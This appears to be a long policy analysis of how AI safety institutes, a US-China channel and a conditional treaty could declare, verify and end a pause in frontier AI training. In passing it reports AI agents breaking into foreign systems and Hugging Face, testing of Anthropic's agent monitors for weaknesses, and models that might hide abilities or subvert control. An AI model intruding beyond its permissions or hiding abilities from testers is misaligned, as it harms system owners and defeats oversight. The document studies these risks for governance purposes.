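| Usual timing | After something has gone wrong | Before release, if possible |
| Expected response | Not announced | A pause |

By 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents would count or what the recipient should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise. The published terms don't make clear whether the United States would have to report such an incident to China. Australia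 belongs to the Network but is not part of the channel, so it could learn about a similar Chinese incident only if the US government shared the information.

EconoTimes also cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria for an alert, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. This is a realistic worry for an AI agent that breaks into foreign computers by itself. A quick message that the intrusion was an accident could prevent a serious crisis, and that alone may make the channel valuable.

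Neither government has announced a role for CAISI or any other institute in the dialogue. An institute would be well suited to the exchange of testing practices, since Treasury officials do not test models. CAISI could bring the Network's published guidance, and the Chinese side could bring the researchers behind Fangsheng. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Agreement on how to run one hacking test would be a modest result, but both countries would need it before they could recognise the same danger.

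The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither leader is reported to have discussed a pause.

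### Whether China should join

Before the Network's first meeting, IAPS set out the case for including China. China is close to the frontier and has shown some willingness to work with others on safety. Autonomous cyberattacks and engineered diseases would not stop at the borders of member states. Wider membership could also bring more money and legitimacy, and make countries less likely to adopt incompatible safety standards.

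For a pause, coverage is the most important of these reasons. Chinese officials would see a declaration by ten members as a demand from America and its friends. They would find the result harder to dismiss if a Chinese institute had helped write the test.

The first objection to including China is secrecy. An institute may not want to share a model's architecture, or its own techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, with a country that could use them to build stronger systems. IAPS also warned that companies may refuse voluntary testing if they expect the results to be shared widely. If a Chinese official were in the meeting, the three members with regular access to unreleased models would probably tell the other seven less. People might also stop admitting mistakes. In the pilot, Singapore's team might have been less willing to open its logs if a rival had been watching.

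Under consensus, a Chinese member could also veto a warning about DeepSeek, just as the American institute could veto one about OpenAI. A five-vote rule would remove most of this problem.

China could take part without full membership. IAPS suggested that it could become an associate member, a proposed status that carries no vote. Britain did something similar at its 2023 summit, inviting Chinese officials to some meetings but not others. Alternatively, the members could admit particular Chinese scientists or institutions as observers. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, hinted at inviting Chinese scientists to the San Francisco launch. IAPS thought that short projects would suit such guests, because a failed project would end by itself and the members could use what they learned in the next one.

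When IAPS was writing, China had no official national institute to invite. In February 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the institutes abroad. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a June 2025 paper by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest, describes a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, that mainly represented China in international discussions. The association makes it easier to find somebody in China to talk to, but its existence does not show that it could examine an unreleased model from Alibaba.

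A Chinese body could also stay outside the Network and issue its own declaration in parallel:

| Arrangement | What the Chinese side would see | Its power over a declaration | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full membership | Whatever all members share | A veto under consensus, one vote under a five-vote rule | Other members would share less |
| Associate or observer status | Selected projects and guidance | None | China might ignore a warning it had no vote on |
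| Parallel declaration | The agreed test and the published verdicts | Full control of its own, none over the Network's | Either side could hide a danger at home |

In the parallel version, the Network and the Chinese body could first agree on a test and on the result that counts as dangerous. Both would then run it on several open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's and Meta's, and correct their methods until their scores matched. Next, each would test its own side's closed models without showing the other any weights or transcripts. If a model reached the dangerous result, its side would publish the verdict, and both would call on developers in their own countries to pause.

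This design fits the present politics best. No American company would have to show a model to Beijing, and each body would make findings against its own country's companies, which a rival is most likely to believe. Its obvious weakness is that comparing scores on open-weight models proves that both bodies can run the test, but not that they will report honestly when a closed model fails it. Each government would also fear being the only one to pause, and easing that fear would require checks on training and perhaps a treaty that includes China.

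China seems unlikely to be invited to join the Network for now, since the US government sees countering authoritarian influence as one purpose of CAISI's participation. Admitting Chinese observers to a single project, or working quietly with China on a shared test through the new dialogue, would take much less political will.

### Whether a pause would hand China the lead

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing down is that China would not. In June 2026, Bessent said the biggest risk to America on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he added that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win The AI*, 2026). Trump told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want rules that would put the country in "a deep second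 position".

This view depends on the United States having only a short lead over China in AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, estimated in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. If he was right, a six-month pause by American companies alone would use up the whole lead.

Supporters of a slowdown can start from nearly the same figure and conclude that there is room for a short pause. They can also cite the American lead in computing power. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing performance in their data and China about 15 per cent. The data are from early 2025 and cover only part of the world's capacity, but a five-to-one advantage would help American companies rebuild a lead after a pause. This is why Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with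 China on safety while keeping the export controls.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the length of the pause. Let L be the lead, measured as the months that Chinese developers would need at their normal pace to reach the current American level. If American companies pause for P months and Chinese developers continue at a fraction r of their normal pace, the remaining lead is

L − r × P

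Chinese developers might slow down during an American pause because they would have fewer new ideas to copy. American officials also accuse them of "distillation", or training a model on a stronger model's answers. The last column assumes, for illustration, that they slow to two-thirds of their normal pace.

| Lead before the pause | Length of the pause | Lead left if China keeps its pace | Lead left if China slows to two-thirds |
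|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3 months | 4 months | 5 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 7 months | 12 months | China leads by 5 | China leads by 1 |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| 4 months | 6 months | China leads by 2 | None |
| 4 months | 12 months | China leads by 8 | China leads by 4 |

Under each of these estimates, some of the American lead would remain after a three-month pause and none after a twelve-month pause. If all American companies had matched Anthropic's six-week delay, it would have used up about a fifth of a seven-month lead. But the extra "year or two" that Amodei hopes for before models reach critical capabilities is longer than any of the estimated leads. American companies could not pause that long on their own without losing their lead, so his plan depends on China slowing down too, either by agreement or because it lacks chips.

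The calculation leaves out the possibility that worries both sides most. If a model can design its own successor, progress may speed up so much that a lead of a few months becomes decisive. Opponents of a pause conclude that this would be the worst time to stop. Their argument is strong if the first company to build such a model can control it and the main danger is the wrong government controlling it. The argument is much weaker if the institutes have just found that staff can no longer check the model's work. In that case, a company that carries on may only be the first to lose control, and China would gain little from coming second.

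The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent said in May he did not think there would be AI talks with China if China were leading. Both camps should take this argument seriously too. If he is right, the American lead is also what makes Beijing willing to negotiate, and a long unilateral pause would give up that lead before the two governments had agreed on anything. It would be better to agree on the shared test and the matching promises while the lead lasts, and to keep any pause before then short.

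## Giving the institutes authority by treaty, and checking that a pause holds

Shared tests and matching promises would leave each government free to change its mind. A treaty would commit governments in advance to act on the institutes' findings, and one published proposal gives the institutes almost exactly this role.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

In November 2024, the month the Network launched, Otto Barten proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in TIME. Barten directs the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that informs the public about threats to human survival. Signatories, including at least the United States and China, could keep developing AI. They would promise to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once the AI safety institutes judged that AI had come too close to escaping human control.

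Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, worked out the details. Their treaty would operate roughly as follows:

1. The institutes set a compute threshold, a number of calculations above which a training run comes under the treaty. They can revise it and add other measures.
2. Cloud companies check who their customers are and report how much computing each one uses, which helps governments find the runs above the threshold.
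3. The institutes or other public bodies test each of these models at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors check the developer's security and risk management.
4. The institutes must be convinced that the risk is acceptable. They may ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level.
5. If the institutes judge the risk unacceptable, the governments in the treaty make sure that development of the model pauses.

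Testing during training would fill the largest gap in the EU's powers, which are weakest before a model reaches the market. The treaty would ideally cover military models too.

The compute threshold only selects which models to test, but its level matters. Scholefield and colleagues do not choose one, and the proposals they review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Training compute is commonly estimated as six times the number of parameters used for each token, times the number of tokens. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A threshold of 10²⁴ would have covered it, but the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ would not. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so the institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold.

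### What the treaty leaves open

Scholefield and colleagues write as if the institutes would all reach the same judgment. If the British institute found a model's risk unacceptable and the American one did not, governments would not know whether they were obliged to act. Each government might follow its own institute, in which case the American one could protect every American developer. Or a finding by any one institute might bind everyone, so a single mistaken test could stop a company on another continent. The proposal has no voting rule, deadline or appeal to settle such disagreements.

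The institutes' authority is also limited. The paper's abstract gives them "authority to pause development", but the provisions leave governments with final responsibility for enforcement. No institute could order a company to stop. A government that ignored a finding would be breaking the treaty, but the paper doesn't specify a penalty for doing so.

They also don't specify how much risk is too much. In TIME, Barten suggested letting developers continue if they could show that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, which he described as the accepted threshold for nuclear reactors. The later paper cites an American goal for reactors of less than a 0.01 per cent chance of core damage a year, which is five times as high. Tests alone could hardly show that the risk was below either limit. Being 95 per cent confident from experience alone that a yearly risk was below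 0.002 per cent would require about 150,000 years of operation without a disaster (3 ÷ 0.00002). The figure would have to come from a safety case, and experts could dispute every assumption in it.

### Treaties that ban first

Other proposals start with a ban. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a UN treaty that would cap training compute worldwide at 10²¹ operations, according to Scholefield and colleagues. Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, and a new international organisation would monitor and enforce it.

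The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published a draft agreement in 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that could undermine the limits. The institute acknowledges that this would mean giving up some useful technology and the American lead, and that inspections could expose secrets. It proposes introducing the agreement in stages.

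A ban avoids most of the difficulties of a joint declaration. Inspectors would only have to measure computing power, and nobody would need to agree that a particular model was dangerous. But governments would have to give up the benefits of larger models before seeing any evidence that one was dangerous. Barten's treaty requires much less of them at the start, which makes it easier to sign, but it depends on ten or more institutes recognising the danger in time.

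### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that treaties are slow. Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, expect negotiation and ratification to be a "painstaking process" and favour non-binding agreements in the meantime. Scholefield and colleagues reply that governments can begin now with security audits, checks on cloud customers and incident reporting. They add that reports of actual harm could build support for a treaty.

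The history of nuclear test bans supports both sides. The United States and China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but never ratified it, and it has never entered into force. Its members nevertheless built a worldwide network of stations that can detect explosions, and North Korea was the only country known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025. A treaty can therefore influence behaviour even when it is not in force. But a training run, unlike a nuclear explosion, does not shake the ground thousands of kilometres away.

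The United States or China might also refuse to sign. A reader of *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the post that announced the paper, commented that dominant countries resist giving up an advantage, as large polluters have over carbon emissions. In the podcast episode *The case for a conditional AI safety treaty, with Otto Barten* (2025), Barten conceded that relations between Washington and Beijing were unfavourable, but he expected opinion to shift as AI became visibly more capable. He also argued that governments that doubt AI will ever be dangerous enough to meet the treaty's condition for a pause have no reason to refuse, because on their view the pause would never happen.

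That argument is too optimistic. A sceptical government would still have to let in auditors and inspectors, and it might fear a false alarm more than a real one. The condition does help in another way, because a government could sign without conceding that anything was wrong with its companies' current models.

Critics can also point out that the tests are immature, and Scholefield and colleagues agree. They cite the British institute's warning that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also discuss researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that can is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions well and still be little help to a novice who wants to make a weapon.

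Righetti suggests starting with a result that would persuade policymakers to pause development, then designing a test that could produce it. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Such evidence would make a joint declaration much harder to dismiss, though the trial would take longer than an emergency allows. Under the treaty, weak tests might lead to more pauses, because the institutes have to be convinced that a model is safe and uncertainty therefore counts against the developer.

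Giving institutes this power would also make them political. Barten prefers them to the alternatives because they are public bodies, whereas developers are biased when they judge their own models. A reader of his Effective Altruism Forum post, now titled *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, complained that the original headline promised a solution but Barten had left the institutes to work out the crucial details. Barten changed the headline and acknowledged that others would have to decide when to pause.

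His defence covers independence from companies but not from governments. Any government with a large AI industry would have a reason to underfund the institute or appoint a director who is reluctant to call a pause. If ministers publicly set the danger level in advance, the institute would at least have less discretion for them to influence.

A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* on the forum LessWrong asked whether the plan was to "race to the brink" and hope to stop there. This is probably the best objection to the conditional design. The institutes could reduce the danger by testing often and setting the alarm level low enough that a model could not go from acceptable to catastrophic between two tests. But they would need to know how fast models improve, which is harder to predict when AI helps to build its successors.

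The point at which people might lose control of AI may also be closer than it was. In TIME, Barten wrote that all existing AI was far below that level. Less than two years later, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. If he is roughly right, a treaty that governments began negotiating today would probably come too late for the first emergency. Barten's proposal has attracted little public debate of its own in 2026. The law Amodei outlined in November shares its central idea, that public testers should be able to stop a dangerous model during training, but it would be an American law.

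### How anyone would know that training had stopped

Scholefield and colleagues rank four groups of methods for checking compliance, starting with the most feasible. Customs and financial records come first, then remote sensing, inspections, and finally devices built into chips, which need more research. Cloud reports and evaluators inside companies could fill some of the gaps:

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
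|---|---|---|
| Customs, sales and financial records | Who has bought AI chips, and how many | What the chips are doing |
| Satellites, infrared images and power use | Where large data centres are and whether they are running | Whether they are training a model or serving customers |
| Reports from cloud companies | How much computing each customer uses | Developers that own their data centres |
| Inspections | What is running on the day of the visit | What starts after the inspectors leave |
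| Devices built into chips | Where a chip is, and perhaps the kind of work it does | Chips sold without the devices |
| Embedded evaluators | Training records, plans and what the staff know | Whatever the company hides from them |

A pause would be hard to check mainly because a paused company would keep its data centres busy answering customers' questions, which uses the same kinds of chips and much of the same electricity as training. A satellite could detect that our Californian company's data centre was hot, but not whether the heat came from training or from serving customers.

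Suppose that company has 100,000 chips, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves at 40 per cent of its top speed. The company claims to be serving customers with all of them but secretly trains a model on 5,000. Those 5,000 chips perform about 1.7 × 10²³ operations a day (5,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400). The hidden run would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations after 58 days and reach 10²⁶, which the largest training runs had passed in 2025, after about 19 months.

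A check that missed one chip in twenty would therefore be enough to stop a company from secretly completing a huge new model during a three-month pause. It would be much less reliable against improvements to an existing model, which need less computing. It would also miss researchers designing a better training method on paper.

Inspections could help when a state suspects a specific violation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member's territory. But no member used this right in the first 25 years after the convention took effect, perhaps because a demand amounts to a public accusation. Routine visits would not imply an accusation, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body could carry them out, which might reduce suspicion between states.

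### Evaluators inside the companies

The quickest progress in 2026 came from embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer. They can read internal records and question staff, so they are more likely than a satellite to distinguish training from ordinary use.

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe the first attempts. In March, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly examine some of the infrastructure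 data. There was so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of his September plan and called them the key to verifying any promise about pacing. Anthropic committed without waiting for competitors, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. The White House Accord also calls for outside checks, but Basu summed up its terms as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

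Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Evaluators have full editorial control and no significant other business with the company, and their pay does not depend on what they find.
- Companies admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements.
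- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or trade secrets.
- Evaluators have protection against lawsuits and the loss of funding if they reach unwelcome conclusions.
- Their access equals that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

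By mid-October, Anthropic had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI moved more cautiously. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that its team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.

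Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms support their view. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its six-week access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and may report which requests OpenAI refused.

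Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but sees the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. An evaluator that might be sold to the company it examines would have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

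Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, doubts that the evaluators are independent even when the company doesn't pay them. Many of the Forum's member organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement with close ties to AI safety. Many also share people; a member of METR's board, for example, was a founding adviser to Transluce. These ties do not show that anyone has softened a finding, and people with this background may be more likely to exaggerate a danger than to hide one. But opponents of a pause could easily dismiss an alarm that came only from this circle. Staff from several governments' institutes would bring different loyalties and biases.

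### What evaluators could tell a foreign institute

Suppose a pause has begun, but our Californian company secretly keeps training the model, and an evaluator in the building notices. Under terms like OpenAI's, the British or Japanese institute might still learn very little.

Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and a model in training would presumably count as one. It would give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could then decide what to do. Transluce's published terms do not mention any government institute as a recipient.

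Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, restrict publication differently. If an engineer told an evaluator about the secret run, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. OpenAI could also request redactions of confidential evidence, though not merely because a finding was unfavourable. But Apollo could tell the public that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions, so a foreign institute would know that something was wrong but might not know what.

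Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every three months. They also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board and, as the practice matures, to an appropriate government body. They mention that embedded evaluators could check pacing commitments, but quarterly reports would be too slow for that, because a three-month pause might end before the first one appeared. The government body that received concerns about an American company would also probably be American.

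A short statement in a fixed form would suit a pause better. Every week, the evaluators could tell all ten institutes that they had found no training above the agreed level, that they had found some, or that they had been unable to check. This would reveal few trade secrets. The institutes would treat a missing statement as a warning.

The evaluators could also compare the company's logs with chip sales records. If the company had bought 100,000 chips and its logs accounted for only 95,000, they would know to look for the other 5,000. The company would have to accept all this before a pause, and the US government would have to promise not to block the messages. Chinese companies would need a similar arrangement, perhaps with Chinese evaluators, before American companies could trust that the Chinese ones had stopped.

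### What a pause would cover

Barten's proposal became narrower. In TIME, he proposed that governments halt any potentially unsafe training. Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend, governments would pause only the model that the institutes had judged unacceptable.

The narrower pause is fairer to companies whose models have passed their tests, and a mistake would do less harm. But the paused company's competitors could overtake it and soon build models that are just as dangerous. A reasonable compromise would be to stop the named model at once, and stop other developers from training past the same alarm level until the institutes had tested their models too. Developers could continue to work on smaller models and sell existing products.

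A halt to training might also be too narrow if the danger is a model that can design its own successor, because such a model can go on doing research after its training has stopped. The pause would then have to cover the developer's internal use of the model as well, except for supervised safety tests. Developers need to run the model to find out what is wrong with it, so a total ban on using it could prolong the danger.

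### How a pause ends

Scholefield and colleagues do not explain how a pause would end. The wording of the vote could matter as much as the number of votes required. If five of ten institutes have started a three-month pause, the members could then hold a renewal vote, in which the pause ends unless five vote to extend it, or a lifting vote, in which it continues until five vote to end it.

| Members who think the danger remains | Members who think it is over | Members who abstain | Result of a renewal vote | Result of a lifting vote |
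|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 0 | Pause continues | Pause continues |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | Pause continues | Pause ends |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | Pause ends | Pause continues |
| 3 | 0 | 7 | Pause ends | Pause continues |
| 0 | 3 | 7 | Pause ends | Pause continues |

If all ten members vote, a renewal vote and a lifting vote produce different results only in a tie. Abstentions make a much bigger difference. If only the three institutes with access to unreleased models voted, a renewal vote would end the pause even if all three had found that the danger remained, and a lifting vote would continue it even if all three had found that the danger was over.

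The members could avoid this by counting only the votes of institutes that had examined the evidence, and requiring two out of three. With that rule, a renewal vote seems the better choice for a first agreement, because developers and governments would be more willing to accept a pause that expires by itself. However, a company could wait out the pause by refusing access until the three months were over, so the rules should extend it automatically for as long as the developer keeps the testers out.

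The members would also need to agree on what counts as evidence for resuming. Repeating the test that started the pause is not enough, since the developer could train the model to pass it, or the model could learn to hide the ability. A second institute should use a different test that the developer has not seen. In many cases the model would still have the dangerous ability, and the members would have to judge whether the developer could now control it. They would need evidence about the developer's monitoring, what its agents have permission to do, and whether those agents behave as intended, which are the three areas that Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to cover.

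After starting a pause, the institutes could reasonably leave it to the developer to show that resuming is safe, since the developer knows the model best and gains most from resuming. The institutes would check its safety case and vote on whether to end the pause, and the host state would lift its order if the vote passed. If the host state lifted the order against the vote, it should have to publish its reasons, and other governments could keep the model out of their markets.

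Companies could also use a pause to collect more chips. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers had doubled about every nine months. At that rate, a developer that kept building would have 26 per cent more computing power after a three-month pause (2^(3/9) ≈ 1.26). A training run that would have taken four months could then take about 3.2, so the developer would recover more than three weeks of the lost time. Governments could prevent this by limiting the computing power available for each run when training resumed, so that the pause would end with a period of pacing.
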